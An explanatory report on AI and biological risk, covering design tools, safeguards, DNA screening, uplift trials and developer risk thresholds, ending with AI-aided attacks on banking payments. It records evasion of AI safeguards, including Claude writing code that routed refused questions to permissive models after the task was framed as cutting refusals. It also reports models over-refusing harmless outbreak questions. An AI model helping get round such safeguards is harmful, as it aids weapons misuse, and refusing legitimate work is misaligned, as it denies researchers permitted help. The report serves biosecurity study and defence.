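A biological design tool is a specialised AI model that predicts or designs proteins, genomes or other biological molecules. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, the best-known example, predicts the shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. With other tools, a researcher can specify a shape or function and get a sequence that might produce it. Genome models learn patterns from huge collections of DNA, somewhat as language models learn from text, and can generate new sequences.

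Drug and vaccine researchers use AI-enabled biological tools every day. One survey that Chan and colleagues cite counted 1,107 of them in 76 countries. It examined 57 of the most advanced in detail, and 61.5% of the ones it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source.

In September 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported using genome models called Evo to design complete viruses that infect bacteria. They started from ΦX174, a very small virus that biologists have studied for decades, and built and tested roughly 300 designs. Sixteen worked, and some differed considerably from any known natural virus. Viruses of this kind are harmless to people, and doctors hope to use them against infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

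The experiment shows that AI can design a simple working genome, but it is not evidence that AI can design a human pathogen. ΦX174 has only 11 genes and infects bacteria, whose defences are much simpler than a human immune system. Evo's developers had left viruses that infect people, other animals and plants out of the models' training data. The team could test its designs quickly by adding them to dishes of bacteria, but there is no comparable way to test whether a new virus would spread through a human population.

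A working virus is also very different from one that could cause a pandemic. Chan and colleagues note that a dangerous human virus would probably need several further traits, such as the ability to spread efficiently and cause serious illness. They found no published study in which a new human pathogen designed by AI worked in a laboratory. They cite research suggesting that Evo's successful designs stay fairly close to known viruses. That makes entirely new organisms less likely for now, though a close relative of a known pathogen could still be dangerous.

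A shortage of data may slow progress towards more dangerous designs. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold 2 cost only about $1 million, but that the public collection of protein structures behind it took decades of work worth about $12 billion. No collection of similar quality links viruses' genes to how the viruses behave in people. But Righetti and colleagues are unsure how much of a barrier this is, since some narrow tasks may need little data and researchers keep publishing more data.

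### Agents that run the tools

Design tools used to require an expert to install the software, prepare the data and judge the results. AI agents can now do much of this. CRISPR-GPT, a system of cooperating agents, helped junior researchers plan and carry out successful gene-editing experiments. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that attach to 14 chosen targets, an important early step in developing drugs (Owens, 2026, *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*).

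Agents make the division between language models for novices and design tools for experts less clear. A novice can ask for a result in ordinary language and let the agent run the design software, and an expert can have an agent produce and compare many more designs than one person could. Agents may also help people build new tools, because much of that work can be ordinary programming, as it was when three graduate students took four months to build an open model about as accurate as AlphaFold 3.

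An agent working in this way still produces only a design on a computer. Someone has to turn it into a physical organism and test whether it works, and most designs fail. Laboratory robots may eventually do part of this work, but for now a novice with a design still lacks the material and the hands-on skill.

### Refusals and vetted access

The main safeguards each act at a different stage of an attack. Owens describes a report by RAND, a research organisation, that recommends nine measures to limit access to dangerous information, block access to materials, spot misuse and deter attackers. RAND recommends using them together because it does not expect any one to be enough.

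Language models will at first refuse most people who ask for dangerous help. Developers train models to turn down such requests, and many also use classifiers, which are separate AI programs that check questions and answers and block the risky ones. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) tested 52 models on 398 biology questions that a model should not answer for the general public and 144 harmless ones that it should. Each model refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the risky questions.

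The model that refused risky questions most often also refused almost a quarter of the harmless ones, while most models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions. The harmless questions that were refused were mostly close to dangerous subjects, and people working on outbreaks need to ask such questions. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026), a biosecurity researcher, describes asking AI agents to check the facts in a review of the field. Nearly every model refused at some point, and Turner finished the checking by hand.

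Refusals also protect only as well as the least cautious model an attacker can use. In the BioTIER test, one permissive model answered 95% of the risky questions on its own. Marshall and colleagues did not check whether the answers were correct, so a model that answers every question may still give bad advice. That is less reassuring as permissive models become more capable.

A model's safeguards can also change within weeks, so a test result can soon be out of date. When Marshall and colleagues repeated the test on four leading models, two of them refused 12 and 15 percentage points fewer risky questions than before. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 73.5% of the risky questions, up from 45.5%, with almost no change in how it handled harmless ones. Stricter safeguards therefore do not always make a model much less useful.

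Vetted access can protect the public without shutting out scientists. The developer checks who a user is and what the work is for, then lets approved users do more. Owens reports that Anthropic, for instance, withheld protein design and other biological research abilities from general users of its most capable model. RAND's lead author, Steph Guerra, proposes similar tiers of access for the biological data that would be most useful to an attacker.

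The obvious weakness of vetting users is that someone with bad intentions can be approved. If the FBI was right about Ivins, the sender of the anthrax letters would have passed almost any background check. Users can also hide whom they work for. According to Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, Anthropic has warned that researchers linked to hostile states "routinely evade our access controls". Strict checks also favour large, well-known institutions, although a small hospital laboratory may have just as good a reason to use a tool.

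### Why open-weight models escape these controls

Refusals, classifiers and vetted access work best when the developer runs the model on its own computers. They give much less protection with open-weight models, which users can run unobserved and strip of their safeguards. In the BioTIER test, no open-weight model refused more than 47.1% of the risky questions, even with its safeguards intact.

Most biological design tools cannot refuse harmful requests. They work with sequences and shapes instead of ordinary language, so they cannot detect what a user intends. Some developers, including Evo's, therefore leave dangerous viruses out of the training data. This slows misuse but does not prevent it, because a user can train the model further on data from elsewhere. In a small test by Righetti and colleagues, an AI engineer with no biology background used a coding agent to partly reverse this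 kind of safeguard in a weekend.

They judged that the result added little risk, since other public models were already better at the relevant tasks. But they doubt that developers can keep relying on the difficulty of the programming as a safeguard. They want developers to test design tools for biosecurity risks before release, which happens for fewer than 2.5% of biological models. They also want governments to control access to the most dangerous new data.

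An open-weight model does not provide a laboratory or biological material. An attacker who has removed all of its safeguards still has to obtain a biological agent, so checks on physical supplies apply whichever model the attacker uses.

### Screening orders for DNA

Many laboratories order DNA over the internet by sending a sequence to a company, which builds the molecule and posts it back. In 2002 scientists announced that they had made poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and by the middle of that decade private groups had written software to help suppliers catch dangerous orders (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, 2026). The software compares each order with known sequences from dangerous organisms. Careful suppliers also check who the customer is, and a person reviews any order the software flags.

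Comparing orders with known sequences works poorly if a dangerous protein no longer resembles the version on file. Wittmann and colleagues, a team led by Microsoft researchers, tested this weakness in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Science, October 2025). They used AI to generate more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 proteins of concern, which were meant to keep the proteins' function while differing from the known sequences. They then ran the altered sequences through four screening programs.

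One of the four programs missed more than three-quarters of the altered sequences. The team warned suppliers and governments privately, and worked with the software's developers on a fix before publishing. The updated programs caught, on average, 97% of the versions that were most likely to work. The improvement was large, although the two figures are not directly comparable, because the first is for the weakest program on all the altered sequences and the second is an average for those most likely to work.

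The team made none of the proteins for this study, so the results do not show how many of the missed versions would have been harmful. An attacker would not know either, and would have to order and test many of them, risking discovery each time. But the study did show that a design tool could open a gap in screening before most suppliers knew about it. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* argues that fixed lists of dangerous sequences will not be enough once people can easily design new organisms, though it considers that ability well beyond today's AI.

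Screening also has more ordinary weaknesses. Some suppliers do not screen, and no supplier can see what a customer has ordered from its competitors. Laboratories can buy benchtop machines that make DNA on the spot. Sentinel Bio, a non-profit organisation that funds work on screening, lists its goals for 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026). They include having more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers, and having 90% of suppliers correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

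### The law in the United States, Britain and the EU

The White House tightened US rules on 5 November 2026 with a national policy on screening. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must check their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must run only jobs that an approved screening program has cleared.

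The previous American framework, from 2024, relied mainly on suppliers to certify themselves. Under the new policy, the National Institute of Standards and Technology will test the screening programs, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

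The policy's largest gap is that it does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that sells only to private customers can continue to skip screening, and may undercut competitors that pay for it. A future president could also revise the policy, and the standards agency may not get enough money to carry it out. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report based on coverage in Science, quotes Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University as saying that the policy does not require laboratories to replace benchtop machines they already own, and that synthetic DNA is only one route to a dangerous pathogen.

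Only Congress can extend the screening requirement to all suppliers. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes a bill from Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, that would make screening compulsory for every company that sells synthetic DNA to American customers, with audits and tests by mock attackers. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in favour of compulsory screening, along with leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA. Responsible suppliers have a commercial reason to support such a law, because their competitors would have to bear the same costs.

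Britain has relied on voluntary guidance for suppliers, which the government published in October 2024. The EU has no binding requirement yet. The European Commission's draft Biotech Act, from December 2025, would require suppliers to screen orders and check customers, but The Munich Eye's *EU Faces Scrutiny Over Biotech Competitiveness Measures* reports that politicians and industry were still debating the wider draft in July 2026.

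Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that even without a treaty, American rules may lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening to keep their access to the American market. Suppliers with no American customers would not have this incentive, and an attacker needs only one supplier that does not screen.

### Disease surveillance and vaccines

If every earlier safeguard fails, the harm depends on how quickly health authorities notice the outbreak and respond. Doctors may report unusual illnesses, and laboratories can look for genetic traces of germs in patients' samples or sewage. Tests, protective equipment, drugs and vaccines can then limit how many people fall ill. These measures don't require knowing who the attacker was or which AI model they used, and they are also useful against natural epidemics. For that reason, Gronvall argues for spending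 more on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

A vaccine against a new disease can arrive too late for many people. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and Britain approved the first thoroughly tested vaccine less than 11 months later, a record. By then the official worldwide death toll was about 1.5 million. A deliberate release could be harder to contain if it began in several cities at once, or if the attacker used an agent that existing vaccines and drugs do not stop.

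Owens notes that RAND's report also treats preparedness as a deterrent, since an attack that is likely to fail is less attractive. Preparedness is more likely to deter a state or a group with political aims than a cult like Aum, whose leaders may overestimate their chances. AI could shorten the delay, because the tools that design proteins can also help researchers develop vaccines and treatments.

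### Do restrictions only buy time?

Some specialists think restrictions on AI models can delay dangerous uses but not prevent them. Open-weight models improve every year, so an ability that only a few companies control today may later be available to anyone with a suitable computer. Righetti and colleagues say that data filtering slows or deters attackers without blocking them, and that safeguards which rely on programming being difficult may soon stop working. They expect physical checks such as DNA screening to stay useful for longer.

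Physical checks may weaken too. Monrad and colleagues, who have championed DNA screening, write that because of newer laboratory methods and AI agents, current screening is no longer enough on its own. They expect better screening to close much of the gap, but accept that it may one day be less robust than they had hoped. If so, they say they would put their effort elsewhere. Sentinel Bio is already starting work on other checks, including at automated laboratories and companies that do experiments for hire.

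Delaying attackers' access to AI help is still worthwhile if people use the time to improve defences. Two extra years might allow Congress to extend screening to private buyers, suppliers to replace software that recognises only familiar sequences, and health agencies to cut months from the development of a vaccine. Without that work, attackers would face much the same defences as today when they eventually got the AI help.

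## How much has AI been shown to help with dangerous biology?

AI helps beginners a great deal with written biology problems. Its effect on their laboratory work is less clear, because the few trials that have tested this were too small to give a precise answer. AI models have also improved considerably since then.

### Early experiments and virology tests

In a 2023 classroom exercise at MIT, students took less than an hour to get chatbots to name germs that might cause a pandemic and suggest how someone might obtain them. But nobody checked how much the students could have found with a search engine.

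Two experiments published in 2024 made that comparison, and Chan and colleagues summarise both. OpenAI gave biology tasks related to making a weapon to 100 people, half with doctorates and half students. Those who had GPT-4 and the internet were slightly more accurate than those who had only the internet, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. RAND asked small teams to plan a biological attack and found no significant difference between the plans of teams with and without a language model. Both experiments used models that are now several generations old, so they are mainly of historical interest.

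By 2025, language models were outscoring specialists on written tests. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virology laboratories. The leading model in early 2025, OpenAI's o3, scored 43.8%, while virologists scored 22.1% on questions limited to their own areas of expertise.

Both scores look low because the marking is strict. Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out every true statement and no false ones. On a question with six statements, someone who judges each statement correctly 78% of the time will get the whole question right about 22% of the time, while someone who is correct 87% of the time will get it right about 43% of the time. The model clearly did better than the virologists, but it did not know twice as much.

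Open-weight models have since outscored the experts too. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), released in November with the company's first open-weight model, compares 13 such models on several biology tests. The experts answered only selected questions on some tests, so the comparison is approximate.

| Test | Typical expert score | Beam | Best of the 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|
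| Practical virology (text questions only) | 21% | 52% | 56% |
| Laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens | 31% | 61% | 61% |
| Routine molecular biology | 33% | 49% | 59% |
| Advanced research problems | 14% | 38% | 48% |

An attacker using one of these models could therefore get written answers that are better than those most specialists would give. Researchers have to test beginners in a laboratory to find out whether they could act on those answers.

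### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the largest trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no experience of laboratory biology. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models were the best then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block risky questions.

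The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Staff told them what to achieve but not how, and left them to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The five tasks were harmless, but together they resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

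Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The AI group did better on some of the individual tasks. In growing cells, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was unlikely to be due to chance alone, though this is weaker evidence than it would be if the study had compared only one task. Hong and colleagues also split the work into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. AI therefore seems to have helped people get started and make progress, even if it did not help them finish.

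The models were least useful for assembling DNA. They often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and beginners were unlikely to notice. Participants who used AI more were no better at growing cells than those who used it less. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone than by reading instructions.

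By the eighth week of the trial, participants with AI thought it was less helpful than they had in the second week, while those without it had become more convinced that it would have helped them.

### Why nine successes settle so little

The result leaves open whether AI made a difference, because only nine people completed the core tasks. If three more people with AI had finished and two fewer without it, the completion rates would have been 9.1% and 3.9%, and AI would have appeared to more than double the chance of success.

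If AI doubled a beginner's chance of finishing from 4% to 8%, a trial of this size would produce, on average, about three successes without AI and six with it. But in nearly one in five such trials, the AI group would, by chance, do no better than the other group.

Hong and colleagues planned their trial for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, much higher than the rates they saw. They calculate that, at the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

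They also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and people's ability. They estimate that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This means AI might have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. The model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helped at least a little. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a test planned in advance.

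The trial is still good evidence against a very large effect, such as a fivefold increase, for beginners using mid-2025 models. It also showed that the work is so hard that even if AI had doubled the internet group's success rate, about 87% of the participants would still have failed.

A smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, points in the same direction. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues asked ten staff with no laboratory experience to get bacteria to make a harmless protein. Three of the five with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, a lead at least that large would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

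Participants at Los Alamos could also ask an expert for help when they were stuck, so their success rates do not show what beginners can do alone. During the preparations, an earlier version of ChatGPT that could take video and speech as well as text often told volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. The problem seemed to disappear when the team switched to o1.

By mid-2026, researchers had published at least 11 trials comparing people with and without AI on biological tasks. Only the Boston and Los Alamos trials took place in a laboratory, and neither included trained biologists.

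### Larger gains at a computer

Beginners gain far more from AI when they only have to answer questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 beginners difficult problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, and alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and most did one long task.

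Across eight sets of tasks, the beginners were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as with the internet alone, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The bottom of that range is about the same as the top of the range in the Boston trial. On three of the four tests with expert scores, beginners with AI beat experts using only the internet. The experts had at most half an hour for each question, which may have made the beginners look better.

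The models often scored higher on their own than beginners did with the models' help. The beginners must sometimes have rejected a good answer or failed to ask for one, so the models' knowledge was not the only limit on their scores. Most participants (89.6%) also reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

A written test can overstate how much AI helps in practice, partly because whoever wrote the question has already done some of the work. A question about a failed experiment describes the failure precisely and includes the details that matter. A beginner in a laboratory may not realise that anything has gone wrong, and may leave out the vital detail when asking for help. A beginner who acts on a bad answer can also lose a week.

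Test scores also count each answer separately, but one mistake can ruin a laboratory procedure. The chances of getting each step right multiply, as they do for the stages of an attack, so a beginner with a 95% chance of getting each of 20 steps right has a 36% chance of completing them all without an error.

### Planning an attack on paper

Making a plan is a step between answering questions and doing laboratory work. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights asked 527 people without specialist knowledge to plan hypothetical attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some used only the internet, and others had an AI model that had not yet been released. A third group wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model's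 help the next day. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which ones involved AI.

Gupta and colleagues counted AI's help as "material uplift" only if it improved a score by at least a tenth of its full range, and by more than chance could explain, for both new and revised plans. They found material uplift only for radiological weapons. Further training and stronger filters brought the model back below the threshold before its wider release.

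In biology, experts rated the model's instruction as good as an expert teacher's in 19% of cases, compared with 69% in chemistry. The AI-assisted biological plans were weak, and the more sceptical group of reviewers put their average chance of causing mass casualties at 2.6%.

The study is evidence against large effects on planning, but a smaller improvement would not have counted as material. Nobody carried out the plans, so their chances of success are only the reviewers' estimates.

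Reflection AI ran a much smaller trial before releasing Beam. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for recreating a virus that caused a historical pandemic. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. An expert marked the plans against a list of necessary elements. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but the median in both groups was zero. One person using Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

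Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives beginners material help. The trial cannot establish this by itself, because it compared one model with another and had no group using the internet alone, so it could not measure uplift. One participant's score of 56 is also a reason for caution, since attackers would need only one member who could use AI that well. But with only ten people in each trial group, that participant may simply have been unusually able.

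### Are the trials already out of date?

The most obvious objection to the Boston trial is that it used old AI models. One of its senior authors, writing for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, notes that companies released four new leading models while the trial was running. Many more have followed, and AI agents can now do biological work that a beginner in 2025 had to manage step by step.

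Some of this progress is on problems that held the beginners back. Wrong DNA sequences were common in the trial, and Hong and colleagues point out that newer systems built for biology make far fewer such errors. In one set of tests that Chan and colleagues describe, every AI agent beat the typical expert at designing pieces of DNA, and a model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot followed to assemble DNA correctly.

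Chan and colleagues cite the analysis that responds to the trial and considers the skill barrier overstated. It found that recent models can accurately guide someone through recreating a known virus. But the accuracy of the guidance doesn't show how many beginners could follow it successfully.

The models in the Boston trial included o3, which was already outscoring virologists on tests, and beginners still gained little from it. Higher test scores alone therefore don't show that the trial's result is out of date. A better argument that it is out of date is that newer models can now do parts of the work themselves, which leaves users with less to understand and fewer chances to make mistakes. That seems likely to increase uplift in the laboratory, but nobody has published a trial that measures by how much.

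The participants may also have got less out of the models than a determined attacker would. They had only four hours' training in using AI, and 40% of those with access to AI never uploaded a picture of their work. They could not study outside their sessions, whereas an attacker might practise for months.

In other ways the trial was easier than a real attack. Participants had a working laboratory, the right materials in stock and no reason to hide what they were doing. They also did the tasks, some of them simplified, separately rather than as one project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, and the METR essay says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect.

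There is less evidence about experts, who may gain more from AI than beginners do. In tests of Claude Mythos Preview that Anthropic reported in 2026, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on planning tasks when they used the model and 0.37 when they had only the internet. The evaluators considered none of the plans fully workable. These tests were also on paper, but they used a more recent model.

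### Five research projects that worried Anthropic

Trials show what people can do with AI when researchers ask them to. AI companies can learn what people actually try to do by looking at how customers use their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases of biological research that could have contributed to weapons development. Anthropic believes no private company had published evidence of this kind before. The people involved were working scientists, and they or their suppliers had got around Anthropic's ban on use from certain countries.

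The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research, planned for a military institute, would have made a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade the immune system better. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists hidden access to Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The operator then changed the platform so that questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change, because the operator had presented the task as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals.

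In another case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers blocked this work on its stronger models, so the researcher used weaker ones. Anthropic judged that the weaker models provided mainly clerical help.

A customer of a different reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application in about an hour. The stated aim of the research was to weaken a virus from the family that includes smallpox by removing a gene. The classifiers allowed the drafting, although the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen a virus.

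The other two projects involved venoms and toxins, which can be used as medicines or poisons. Both projects had largely medical stated aims and support from a state research programme. One of the researchers told Claude to keep its descriptions of the agents vague in progress reports. The classifiers let most of this work through because Anthropic had designed them to keep beginners from making known weapons, not to assess new research by trained scientists.

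Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm, and the evidence it published could not show that they did. Vaccine developers need to know how viruses evade immunity, and someone in a country without access to Claude may get around the ban just to use a better tool. Even the scientists in a secret state programme may not know the purpose of their work, as many at the Soviet Union's Biopreparat did not. Anthropic withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries, so outsiders cannot check its suspicions.

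Anthropic says the cases are not evidence that AI-assisted biological threats are imminent. When it searched a month of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

The cases are good evidence that trained researchers want these models enough to evade restrictions, and that blocking accounts may stop them only briefly. But the cases are weak evidence of uplift, because nobody knows what the same scientists would have achieved without Claude. A virologist who gets a grant application from Claude in an hour saves a lot of time, but could probably have written it anyway.

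### How developers rate their own models

Developers have to decide how to protect a model before this evidence is complete. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people make existing types of weapons. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a model would reach the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the rare expertise that a well-funded team needs to design and use a new weapon.

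Throughout 2026 Anthropic has treated its leading models as above the lower threshold and below the higher one, with varying confidence:

- **Claude Mythos 5 (June).** Anthropic called its decision that the model fell short of CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help attackers who already had ample resources.
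- **Claude Opus 5 (July).** Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for this model, a report on its pre-release tests, gives the same classification.
- **Claude Mythos 5.1 (September).** The model again fell short of CB-2, with some uncertainty, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September.
- **Claude Opus 5.5 (September).** Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 treats it as having reached CB-1.
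- **Claude Mythos 5.2 (November).** Anthropic judged that its newest model had not crossed CB-2 either.

Treating a model as CB-1 does not mean that anyone has shown it can help a beginner build a weapon. Anthropic was confident that its 2025 models could not give meaningful help to a skilled user. It says it can no longer offer that assurance, so it has added stronger safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI reasoned similarly in July 2025, when it began treating its ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological capability without firm evidence that the agent could help a beginner cause severe harm.

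Reflection AI rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited" because Beam adds nothing material to what comparable open-weight models already offer. This comparison is reasonable for one release, since the other models would still be available if Beam were withheld. But small increases can add up over many releases. If each of ten successive models gave attackers 10% more help than the one before, each increase could pass as minor, yet the tenth model would give about 2.6 times as much help as the model before the first.

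In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability in advance. MCNAIR, reviewing the evidence for Mythos 5.1, points out that Anthropic relies heavily on tests that people must carry out. The newest automated test for CB-2 that MCNAIR's reviewers knew of dated from May.

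A large part of the problem is that large trials take longer than companies usually have before a release. According to the METR essay, companies usually have between a few days and a few weeks from the end of training to the planned release. The Boston trial lasted eight weeks, and four people spent more than a year on the project. The essay proposes running large trials about every six months and using quicker tests in between.

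That would work best for models that stay on their developer's computers. If a trial showed that such a model was more dangerous than expected, the company could tighten its safeguards within days. It could not do this with an open-weight model, so the case for thorough testing before release is much stronger there.

### What would raise or lower concern

The most useful next step would be to repeat the Boston trial with current models, including agents, and with many more people. A trial would need at least 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as before, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from the internet group's 6.6%. The first trial cost $1.9 million, a small sum for the companies whose models it tested. According to the METR essay, finding skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money.

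Concern should rise if beginners with AI complete the whole sequence much more often than those without it. If the completion rate rose from 7% to 22%, for example, AI would have enabled about one in seven beginners to succeed where they would otherwise have failed. Concern about beginners should fall if a trial large enough to detect a doubling of the completion rate finds no difference, particularly if participants have had months to practise with the models.

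A laboratory trial with trained biologists would fill the largest gap in the evidence. There are fewer of them than beginners, but they are much closer to being able to do harm, and the cases that Anthropic described involved people like them. Such a trial would be harder to run, because experts are expensive to recruit and the tasks must be difficult without being dangerous. The most worrying result would be that AI let ordinary biologists do work that now requires a rare specialist, rather than only helping them finish familiar work sooner.

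A confirmed plot would be the most direct evidence, but its importance would depend on what the AI had contributed. A few questions to a chatbot would prove little, since people planning attacks also use search engines. Concern should rise sharply if investigators found that a model's advice had helped the attackers solve a practical problem they had been stuck on for months. If the attackers had followed the model's advice closely and still failed, that would be somewhat reassuring about that model, but not about its successors.

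## Could AI-aided attackers stop banks and payments from working?

AI-aided attackers could plausibly stop several banks from making payments for a day or more. To cause a financial crisis, they would probably also have to disrupt payments for longer, corrupt the banks' records, or frighten people into withdrawing money from banks that were still working.

### How banks pay one another

Large banks keep money, called reserves, in accounts at their country's central bank. When a customer of one bank pays $1 million to a customer of another, the central bank takes $1 million from the first bank's reserves and adds it to the second's.

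In the United States, most large payments between banks go through Fedwire, a system run by the Federal Reserve. *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2020) puts the average daily total for 2018 at about $2.8 trillion, more than the total reserves of American banks at the time. Banks can send more than they hold because they receive payments throughout the day and pass much of the money on, so a bank that stops paying leaves others short of money for their own payments.

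The system also depends heavily on a few banks. The five most active of Fedwire's roughly 6,500 institutions sent close to half of all payments by value, about $1.4 trillion a day, according to Money and Banking's *Cyber risk, financial stability and the payments system*.

A bank has enough liquidity if it can pay its debts when they fall due. It is solvent if its assets are worth more than its debts. A solvent bank can still run short of liquidity, because most of its assets are loans that borrowers will repay over many years.

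In a bank run, so many people withdraw their money at once that a bank short of cash can become insolvent. Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 billion and has $15 billion in reserves and $95 billion in loans, which leaves a cushion of $10 billion. If it has to sell loans in a hurry, it may get only 80% of their value. At that price, by the time depositors have withdrawn $55 billion, the bank has used up its reserves and sold $50 billion of loans for $40 billion, losing its entire cushion.

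Depositors who withdraw early get all their money, so anyone who expects a run has a reason to act first. Fear alone can therefore ruin a sound bank and very quickly bring down a weak one. In March 2023, after Silicon Valley Bank announced losses on its bonds, customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, in a day.

### From a software flaw to a run

A shared dependency is software, a supplier or a model that many institutions rely on, so that one fault can hit them all at once. Banks share operating systems, cloud companies, security tools and a great deal of open-source code. An attack through one of these could become a crisis in four steps:

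1. Attackers find a flaw in widely used software and exploit it at many banks before the banks have installed a fix.
2. Some of the banks stop sending payments, because their systems are down or they can no longer trust their records.
3. Banks that were expecting this money run low on reserves. Others don't know who will be next, so they delay their own payments to keep cash, which economists call hoarding.
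4. Depositors and lenders hear that payments are failing and take their money out of any bank they doubt.

AI matters most at the first step. In the International Monetary Fund (IMF) note *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) argue that the main danger is the scale of attacks, more than any new kind of attack. AI can find flaws in widely used technology faster, and attackers can then use the same flaw against many institutions within a short time.

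Banks used to have time to protect themselves from newly discovered software flaws. Researchers who find a serious flaw often give the supplier up to 90 days to fix it before they publish, and attackers then needed more time to turn the published flaw into a working attack. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that watches for threats to the whole financial system, says in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) that the latest models can reportedly shorten this timeline to less than a day. Even the fix can help attackers, because an AI model can compare the old and new code to find the flaw.

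The last step is less certain, because customers cannot withdraw money from a bank whose systems are down. Eisenbach and colleagues point out that this weakens the incentive to rush, since even the first in the queue get nothing. But a company that cannot reach its account at one bank may draw on its accounts at others, and depositors elsewhere may fear that their own bank is next. AI agents that move deposits automatically could speed up these withdrawals.

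The ESRB report includes three invented scenarios of how an attack might develop. In the mildest, criminals steal from smaller institutions over many months. Only one bank fails, but worried customers gradually move their money to larger banks. In the most severe, a hostile state attacks the systems that settle payments and trades while spreading false information to cause panic. It also leaks its AI model so that criminals can attack too.

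### A "pre-mortem" of the American payment system

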